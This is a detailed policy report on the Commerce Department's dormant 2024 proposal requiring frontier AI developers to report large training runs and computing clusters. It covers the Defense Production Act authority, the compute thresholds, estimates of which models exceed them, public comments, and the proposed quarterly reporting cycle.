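# How Often Frontier AI Developers Must Report to the US Government, and What Triggers a Report

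## Where the reporting rules come from

Reporting rules legally require frontier AI developers to tell a government about the training of the largest AI models, or about the computers that can train them. The main American attempt at such a rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls and surveys the defence industrial base, the companies whose products the armed forces depend on. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed that companies with models or computers above a certain size report to it every quarter. Trade associations said once or twice a year would be enough, while AI safety organisations wanted fuller reports, including some between the quarterly dates. As far as the public record shows, the proposal never became law. It did give definite answers to most of the questions such a rule raises, such as who must report,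 what triggers a report, when reports are due, and under what law.

### Training runs, training compute and clusters

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, the developer starts with more or less arbitrary weights and has computers adjust them repeatedly, using huge quantities of text, images or other data, until the outputs improve. BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal defines a training run broadly, as any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data. This covers both the long first phase (pretraining) and later refinement (fine-tuning), such as the kind in which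 people's ratings of answers guide the adjustments.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. BIS proposed a threshold for models of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. No single chip could perform that many operations in a useful time, so developers connect thousands of chips with fast networking to form a computing cluster. A cluster's size is the maximum number of operations it could perform per second, so a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running longer.

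A government might want reports before a model is released partly because the weights already exist by then and a thief can copy them. If the developer publishes them, nobody can recall them. Reports about hardware give officials earlier notice. Companies plan clusters well ahead, and the largest training runs last weeks or months, so officials who know a run is coming have time to ask how the developer will test the model and guard the weights. Compute is also a practical basis for reporting rules because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody fully knows what the model will be able to do.

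### Two powers in one agency

BIS is best known for licensing exports. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States or change hands abroad. Since October 2022, US companies have typically needed such a licence to sell advanced computing chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

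The 2024 proposal instead used the power to collect information under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry towards military needs. Most of the Act concerns contracts and money. The government can require manufacturers to fill its orders first, or lend to companies that expand production of scarce goods. To inform these decisions, Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department delegated it to BIS.

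BIS ordinarily uses section 705 to conduct industrial base surveys, under Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. When the Defense Department, NASA or another agency wants to know the state of an industry, BIS sends the companies in it a questionnaire about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, which they must answer. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 bars the government from disclosing the answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defence.

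A reporting requirement restricts a company less than a licensing requirement does. An exporter may not ship without a required licence, but under the 2024 proposal a developer could have started a training run the day after telling BIS about it. BIS could have sent questions and required answers, but the proposal did not allow it to forbid or delay the run.

The two are easy to confuse because an export-control agency wrote the proposal, and the official who signed it, Thea Rozman Kendler, was Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. The staff contact, however, worked in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which runs the surveys. The two have since become even harder to separate because export rules can impose reporting duties of their own. BIS's rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips exempts US-headquartered recipients in five countries from a new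 licence requirement but requires them to report monthly, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### From executive order to dormant proposal

The proposal began with Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 he directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example in BIS's later definition is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

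The order required companies to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, along with what the company had done in response. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The order also tied these reporting requirements to the DPA, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024).

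The order set no specific reporting interval, requiring only that companies developing models provide information "on an ongoing basis". BIS chose the quarterly schedule itself and asked for public comments on it, among other points.

On 26 January 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) publicized the new duty. BIS needed no new rule for the survey because section 705 already allowed it to question companies directly. The 2024 proposal would have turned this single request into a standing duty by adding section 702.7 to the survey regulations.

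BIS released the text on 9 September 2024, published it two days later and took comments until 11 October. A proposed rule is not binding, and the agency still had to consider the comments and publish a final version. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the document as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry on *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy collected on 15 November.

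President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his AI policy. The proposal had cited the order as part of its legal authority and taken much of its list of questions from it.

There is no sign that BIS issued a final rule. It is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew the proposal or simply left it alone, so "dormant" is a safer word than "withdrawn". Either way, the proposal does not require developers to report anything.

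The revocation left the underlying power intact. Congress enacted Section 705, and the 2012 order delegated the power to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service still described that order as operative in August 2026. BIS could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey, like the one in January 2024, without reviving the proposal. It would need only a reason connected with national defence and an unexpired DPA.

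### Whether the Act is in force

The second condition could fail because most of the DPA expires unless Congress extends it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It has also let the Act lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the few sections that never expire, and section 705 is not among them.

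Recent renewals have been short. The one that ended the 2025 lapse ran only to 30 January 2026. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to move the expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, updated February 2026). On 1 September 2026 the House took up a stopgap funding bill with a clause that would move it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill the next day (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

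The information power is in force in late November 2026 and ends on 11 December unless Congress acts again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another stopgap among the likely outcomes for the government funding and other authorities that expire that day. A partial government shutdown is also possible.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would renew the DPA for longer, until 30 September 2031, and raise the maximum fine for refusing information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also give the committee that coordinates use of the DPA across government a subcommittee on emerging technology, which would have to consider artificial intelligence among other fields. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

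These gaps are awkward for a duty with fixed reporting dates. If the quarterly rule had been in force in 2025, its October notification date would have fallen within the lapse, and BIS would have been asking for reports under an expired statute. Export licensing does not have this problem because it rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

### The defence rationale and the charge of overreach

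Because section 705 serves the national defence, BIS had to explain why it needs AI developers' training plans. In its Federal Register notice, BIS first says that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar use them to clean up signals, and cybersecurity firms use them to detect attacks sooner. More capable models could improve all of these products, and other countries are working to build them into their own forces. BIS concludes that the government needs to know how many US companies are developing such models, or have the hardware to do so, to judge whether it should stimulate more development.

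BIS also argued that the government needs to know how developers train and test their models, because a weapon or sensor that contains an unreliable model may cause an accident. It said the government needs to know about developers' cybersecurity too, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model.

The last step in BIS's argument was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use these models against the United States. BIS therefore wanted the results of tests of whether a model can make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, help to influence events, or copy and spread itself. It argued that the government could use those results to decide whether the defence industrial base needed investment to counter these dangers.

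Critics can fairly reply that this stretches a 1950 mobilisation law a long way. Congress wrote the Act so that the government could find out whether industry could supply a war. A permanent duty on software companies, some of which may sell nothing to the armed forces, to hand over their safety-test results looks much more like product-safety regulation, and Congress has passed no statute creating such a regime for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reading some support when it announced the proposal, describing the information as vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

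This complaint is part of a broader criticism of the Act. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy, under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. He mainly objects to subsidies, which cost money and favour particular companies, so his argument applies only partly to a reporting duty. Congress also made some of the expansion itself, adding emergency preparedness to the definition and later the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

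The defence of BIS's position rests on section 705, which grants a power that expressly "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of the industrial base's capacity to support the national defence. Questions about who is training large models, where, and on how much hardware easily fit that wording and are close to what BIS asks of other industries. Requests for red-team results fit less well. BIS linked those results to defence through the investments that might be needed to counter a dangerous capability, but similar reasoning could justify questions about almost any hazardous product. Because there was no final rule, no company had occasion to challenge the proposal in court, and whether section 705 authorises it remains unsettled.

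Section 705 sets no limit on how often the government may request information. It lets the President require reports and record-keeping at his discretion, which suggests more than a single questionnaire, although one could argue that a "study" comes to an end, whereas the proposal described an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. If the clause supports an annual report, it very probably also supports a quarterly one or one due within days of an incident, so the choice among them is a matter of policy.

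## What the thresholds measure and whom they catch

The 2024 proposal would have required a notification from anyone who crossed either of two thresholds or planned to within six months. In the Federal Register notice, the training threshold was "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The cluster threshold applied to anyone acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that met two conditions. Data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) had to connect its machines, and its theoretical maximum performance for AI training had to exceed 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity".

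Crossing one threshold was enough to trigger reporting. A developer that rented all its chips could cross the training threshold, and a cloud company that had never trained a model could cross the cluster threshold.

### Counting the operations

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third. Some engineers count this multiply-accumulate as one operation and others as two, so the same run can fall above or below a threshold depending on the counting method. BIS specified that it counts as two, so a run reaches 10^26 operations after 5 × 10^25 multiply-accumulates.

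A developer can easily estimate the total for a language model in advance, because it normally decides the number of weights and the amount of training text before it starts. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiply-accumulate when the model produces its output, and about two more when the computers work out how to adjust the weights. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so training takes about six operations per weight per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure.

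The proposal counts fine-tuning as training but does not specify whether to add its operations to those used in pretraining. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on later refinement. The training is reportable only if the two stages count as one run. The proposal also leaves open whether repeated calculations count, though developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later.

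A threshold in operations means little if two companies would report different totals for the same training run. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, raised this general problem in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). It asked BIS to follow counting principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had already agreed on, which would have been an easy fix.

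### From operations to chips and days

The cluster threshold is based on the chips' theoretical maximum speed, which they would reach if they never had to wait for data. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers advertise roughly double the speed for data arranged to allow this. The threshold is defined "without sparsity", so it doesn't count that increase.

On this basis, Nvidia's H100, which developers widely used for training in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s. But the proposal does not specify 16-bit numbers. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers also use in training, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold if 8-bit operations count. BIS's export rules avoid this ambiguity by setting their 12 million threshold in total processing performance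 (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

The networking figure determines which machines belong to the same cluster. Mayer Brown noted that BIS's proposal raised it from the 100 Gbit/s in Executive Order 14110 to 300 Gbit/s. Machines linked at 200 Gbit/s would have counted under the order but not under the proposal. BIS's definition doesn't require machines to be in the same building, so two sites with a fast enough connection could form one cluster.

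A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster averages 40% of its maximum speed, a plausible assumption, the run takes about 29 days.

| H100s in the cluster | Maximum operations per second | Days to reach 10^26 at full speed | Days at 40% |
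|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 36 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 11.6 | 29 |
| 700,000 | 7 × 10^20 | 1.7 | 4 |

A company could thus start and finish a reportable run within one quarter even on a cluster a third of the threshold size, in which case it would have to report the run but not the cluster. The last row corresponds to the largest known AI data centre, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI put at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026. A single run is unlikely to use the whole site, but half of it would reach 10^26 in a little over a week.

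The executive order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform 10^23 operations in about three days, so many universities and small companies could carry out such a run.

The word "primarily" causes the difficulty. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, illustrated this in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* with two models. The first model's training data is 60% biological, while the second has twice as much data, 40% of it biological. The second is trained on a third more biological data, yet only the first is "primarily" biological if the word means more than half. Encode Justice suggested setting either a percentage or a fixed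 quantity of biological data, and admitted that both have flaws. A developer can get below a percentage by adding non-biological data, while a fixed quantity becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less data.

### How many companies and models

BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The estimate could start at zero because, according to BIS, the lowest compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". For this, BIS cited an April 2024 Epoch AI analysis, which also projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 that year if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

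Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to be above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's model-by-model list, which runs to mid-2025, puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and includes only one other model above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was probable. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4 was also above the threshold, at about 5 × 10^26.

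These estimates are rough because most developers no longer publish the details. When the details are missing, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, listed at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, could easily be above the threshold.

Even less is known about the training compute of models released in 2026, and Epoch AI's list has no figure for any of them. The missing models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the leading scores on the institute's index of general capability in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading model with published weights on the institute's cyber index, is also missing. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run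 in September 2026, more than a year after its release, but this probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then. Guesses above 10^27 for some 2026 models circulate online, but they depend on assumptions about chips and training time that the developers have not confirmed.

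In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. For 2030 its central projection was 235, with a range of 61 to 528. Epoch counted only notable models that developers announce, and it counted a model and its later refinements as one. A rule that counted each refined version separately would catch more. Outsiders have little way to check the projection because so few developers publish their compute, but BIS could check it by asking them.

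The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, since a few developers train most of the large ones. Hardware is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had the use of 20% to 30%, much of it rented from those five. The latest official count of companies is BIS's zero to 15, and the number may well have risen modestly since then.

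Besides setting size thresholds, the proposal limited reporting to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It counted universities and research centres as companies. A Chinese company training a model in China with its own staff would generally not have had to report to BIS, however large the training run.

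The proposal also counted plans to cross a threshold. This worried Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which asked when an idea becomes a plan. A start-up might discuss a huge training run long before it has the money for one, and the proposal did not make clear whether it would have to report that discussion.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

BIS wanted to know about models that could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Compute measures how much arithmetic was used to train a model, not whether the model has either ability. The reasons for using it are mainly practical.

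Compute is available as a measure before training, and models trained with more of it tend to perform better, other things being equal. The cost of large runs also keeps small companies below the threshold. An H100 cluster running at 40% of its maximum speed needs about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, one run costs $140 million to $210 million, before salaries and failed experiments. BIS's size limit for a small business was $47 million in annual revenue, so its claim that the rule would spare small companies was sound in 2024.

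The objection to a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from highly capable AI, listed several in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). According to the estimate MIRI cited, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate had held from September 2024 to November 2026, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start of that period would need about 10^25 by the end, a tenth of the threshold.

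A developer can also raise a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, which appeared shortly before the comment period closed, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This computation happens after training, so a threshold on training compute doesn't count it. Fine-tuning for a particular field and giving the model software tools can also improve performance a great deal, and neither adds much to the training compute.

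Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a similar gap. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether, when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger. BIS defines training as a process by which a model learns from data, which suggests that the larger model's compute should not be included.

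That analysis also covers the best-known counterexample, OpenAI's GPT-5. Released in August 2025, it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding, yet it probably used less training compute. Until about September 2024, most language models had used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages, called post-training. Developers then began using new post-training methods to teach models to reason through problems. With these methods, a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one that cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the data and the spare compute for experiments.

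It is unclear whether GPT-5 would have fallen below the training threshold. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI lists, then GPT-5 was below 10^26 as well. But Epoch AI later guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million, which suggests a much larger training run.

The wider pattern is a stronger objection to the threshold than this one case. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 and found that most state-of-the-art models in the following two and a half years used less than three times that, or about 6 × 10^25. Most of the best models of the period, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, would therefore have stayed under the threshold. The largest model also wasn't always the best. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered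 GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Epoch AI, however, expected GPT-5 to be an exception. It reasoned that developers were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon take a large share of total training compute, after which further progress would again need bigger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, but there is no published figure for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that prediction.

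Under the proposal, a threshold decided which companies had to notify BIS, but the detailed questions that followed were to cover "any ongoing or planned activities" related to dual-use foundation models. The proposed definition of such a model mentions tens of billions of parameters but no amount of compute. A company that notified BIS because of a big cluster might therefore have had to answer questions about a dangerous model it trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations. The company could have disputed this, because the notice also says that BIS meant the rule for models meeting its technical conditions. Still, a compute threshold is more useful for identifying companies worth questioning than for identifying their most dangerous models.

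Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of models or to serving users. A threshold on single runs misses all of this work if each experiment is small. The cluster threshold can still cover it, because a company that runs many experiments needs many chips, and a large enough cluster is reportable whatever the company uses it for. Both thresholds miss a company that builds something dangerous by distilling or fine-tuning someone else's model without a very large run or a very large cluster.

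### The objection on behalf of open models

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington technology think tank, opposed the compute thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It argued that some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless, while some trained with less are more dangerous. It also said the rule would be hardest on open-source projects, where developers publish a model for others to use and change.

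BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they protected them. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can answer easily, but an open project may have contributors in several countries working together informally, with no one clearly in charge, and anybody may hold a copy after publication. Mozilla described an American programmer who contributes in spare time to a project that eventually crosses the threshold. As a US citizen, the programmer is a covered person, despite having no control over the project and perhaps not knowing who started it or what its plans are. The Center feared that such people would stop contributing.

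This criticism of the drafting is fair, but it is less convincing as a prediction of who would have had to report, at least for now. A run of 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million, which volunteers do not have. The largest open model on Epoch AI's list, Llama 3.1 405B, comes from Meta, which has a legal department and could easily say who trained it. A volunteer who fine-tunes such a model uses very little compute, and would risk having to report only if BIS added the original training to the total. The rule could fix most of the problem by stating that the duty falls on whoever conducts the run, and only for the operations they perform themselves.

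The question about protecting weights needs a different form for open models, since a company can't guard weights it has already published. But publication is not a good reason to ask for less information beforehand, because it can't be undone. A government that wants to know about dangerous abilities has to learn of them earlier than it would for a closed model.

### Other possible triggers

The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to base the threshold on performance instead of compute, so that a company would report when its model scored above some level. It pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had recommended judging risk by capability in its draft guidelines of July 2024. A performance threshold is closer to what the government cares about, and it would catch a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

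A capability trigger cannot give notice of a training run before it starts, because a developer can test a model only once there is something to test. SIIA, which had its own complaints about the proposal, also told BIS that the usual benchmarks were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change, and that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage. Companies would also run the tests that decide whether they have to report, so they might not test thoroughly.

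Revenue is easier to verify because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold directly exempts small businesses. Some state laws now use revenue together with compute. Revenue alone is a poor guide to who trains advanced models, because many large companies train none, and a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

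A rule could also apply to the whole company, so that any organisation spending more than a certain amount on AI research and development would report on all its significant work, however it divides the compute among runs. By Epoch AI's reading of press figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, so it would qualify every year whether or not a particular model crossed 10^26 operations. A company-wide rule would cover experiments and post-training, and it would remove the incentive to split a run or stop just short of the limit. However, companies would have to agree on what counts as AI research, which is at least as hard to define as an operation.

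None of these measures fully replaces compute. In 2024, MIRI and Encode Justice accepted compute as the best proxy available but expected it to become a worse one. A sensible combination would use compute or spending to decide which companies must report, since they know both in advance, and capability tests to decide how much they must report.

### Who may change the numbers

Executive Order 14110 set the original figures and directed the Secretary of Commerce to update them. BIS promised in its proposal to do so "as appropriate" but gave no timetable. It also wrote the figures into the proposed regulation, so changing them after a final rule would have required an amendment, normally after another round of public comments.

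Commenters wanted a firmer schedule. Mozilla asked for a review every six months, and Encode Justice asked for revisions twice a year. Mozilla feared that an outdated threshold would catch ordinary developers as large training runs became common. That concern calls for raising the threshold, whereas MIRI's warning that better algorithms might make smaller models dangerous calls for lowering it.

Over time, a fixed computing threshold covers more unremarkable models and misses a growing share of the capable ones. By Epoch AI's count, only two models had exceeded the lower threshold of 10^23 operations in 2020. Developers released over 40 at that scale in 2023 alone, and by May 2025 there were at least 324. Over the same years, developers became able to build more capable models with 10^23 operations. The cluster threshold is also becoming outdated. The computing power of the AI chips sold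 each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, enough for 20 clusters at the threshold.

A threshold could instead be set as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI's central projection is that 235 models will exceed 10^26 by 2030, but that only about 11 models that year will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Such a threshold would keep the rule focused on a few developers without constant amendment. The rule would still need a separate test for small but dangerous models, and whoever applied it would have to know the size of the largest run, which only the developers know at present.

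No official has had a duty to revise these figures since President Trump revoked the order. If BIS sent another mandatory survey under section 705, it could set new figures or use none, because BIS selects which companies receive a survey.

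## How the proposed quarterly cycle worked

A company that crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS four times a year. In the Federal Register notice, BIS set the dates at 15 April for the first quarter, 15 July for the second, 15 October for the third and 15 January for the fourth. Each time, the company would have had to identify the reportable activities it planned for the next six months, so an email sent on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October.

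The email could have been short. The law firm Steptoe (2024) read the proposal as allowing a fairly general notification in no standard format, because BIS planned to get the details afterwards by sending questions and instructions on how to answer them.

### From notification to final answer

The company had 30 calendar days to answer BIS's questions. If BIS told the company that its notification or answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days to send a corrected version, and BIS could repeat this until it had a complete one. If complete answers were still unclear, BIS could ask follow-up questions, which the company had seven days to answer, although it could ask for more time.

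BIS gave itself no deadline for sending the questions. Suppose a company notifies BIS on 15 April and receives its questions on 30 April. Its answers are due on 30 May. If BIS points out a gap on 10 June, the company has until 24 June to fill it. If BIS asks for a clarification on 1 July, the company has until 8 July to respond. The next notification is due on 15 July. If BIS instead took 60 days to send its questions, the answers would be due on 14 July, and a training run that began in May could be over by then.

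The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for internet and technology companies, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to give companies 60 days to answer instead of 30 (CCIA, 2024). Companies might have got extra time anyway. The proposal would have added a section to BIS's survey rules, *15 CFR Part 702*, and those rules allow BIS to extend a deadline if the company is making reasonable progress. Extensions are generally for two weeks at most, though a company may ask for more than one, and the original deadline stands until BIS agrees to change it.

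If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to a year in prison as well as the $10,000 fine. These survey rules cover people who ignore a request from BIS, but the first notification would have been due without one. Section 705 of the DPA, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers that case too, because it applies the same penalties to anyone who wilfully fails to do what a regulation under the section requires.

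The same text may let BIS demand reports even after the DPA lapses, as it had by the notification date of 15 October 2025. It entitles the President to collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". BIS could therefore argue that its power to demand reports wouldn't end on 11 December 2026, even if Congress let the Act expire then. The counterargument is that section 705 is among the sections that expire, and the two-year clause expires with it. It is unclear which reading a court would accept.

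### Past activity and planned activity

BIS described the scope of the reports in two ways. In the notice's preamble, which explains the proposal, it wrote that companies would report activities from the quarter just ended and those planned for the following six months. The proposed regulation itself required them to identify activities planned for the six months after notification, but had no matching instruction about past activities.

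A short training run could be planned and finished between two reporting dates. Suppose a developer decides on 16 April to train a model, starts on 1 May and finishes within the month, which is possible on a cluster at the threshold size. On 15 April it had not yet planned the run, and by 15 July the run is over. Under the preamble, the developer reports the finished run in July, but on a narrow reading of the regulation, it might never have to report it.

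Steptoe took the broader view that companies had to report both past and planned activity. Parts of the regulation support this. The duty applied to anyone who "engages in" a reportable activity, and BIS named each notification date after the quarter that had just ended. But only the regulation would have bound companies, and BIS could have settled the matter by adding a sentence about the past quarter.

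The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, also read the proposal broadly and wanted the first notification to go further back. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, wrote on its behalf that a company should first summarize all its reportable activities to date and its current safety and security measures, then report changes each quarter. Otherwise, officials would have to judge a planned run without knowing what the company had already built or how well it protected its models. BIS already had a baseline for companies that had completed the January 2024 survey, and those companies would have reported only additions, updates and changes. A company that had not received the survey would have covered only a single quarter in its first report.

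### How a company left the system

A company with nothing more to report would have had to send BIS an affirmation of no reportable activities for each of the next seven quarters. For example, if its last notification was on 15 April 2025, the affirmations would have been due quarterly from 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027. After that, it would not have had to file again until it had something new to report. The affirmations would have let BIS distinguish a company that had stopped its reportable activities from one that had forgotten to file.

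Requiring seven affirmations makes sense only with a quarterly schedule. If BIS had moved to annual notifications and kept that number, a company that trained one large model would have had to file affirmations for seven years.

It was also unclear whether a company with a finished cluster could stop reporting. The regulation applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and a company that has owned one for two years is doing none of these. Under a literal reading, that company could send seven affirmations of no activity and then stop reporting while still running the cluster. But in the preamble, BIS referred to companies that "possess" clusters and said that a company with no changes since its last report could send a simple notification saying so.

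Three trade associations noticed the problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and SIIA asked the same about models and clusters in continuous use. CCIA suggested that the company simply affirm that the cluster or model was still in operation. This suggestion is close to what BIS described in the preamble, and it would have kept the record current with little work for anyone.

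### What BIS would have asked

BIS's questions had to cover four subjects. Three repeated the executive order's list: training activities and their protection, the ownership and security of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth was any other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. Because the fourth subject was open-ended and BIS reserved the right to go beyond all four, a company could tell from the proposal when it had to report but not how much it would have to write. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation, and to consult again before changing it.

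Existing law set some limits on BIS surveys. Before sending one, BIS must establish its scope and purpose, and it may not ask for data that duplicate adequate and authoritative information already available to it. But BIS explained in its 2015 rule on industrial base surveys that it may ask for information another agency holds if BIS itself cannot get it. A developer that had shared its test results with the US AI Safety Institute might therefore have had to send them to BIS as well.

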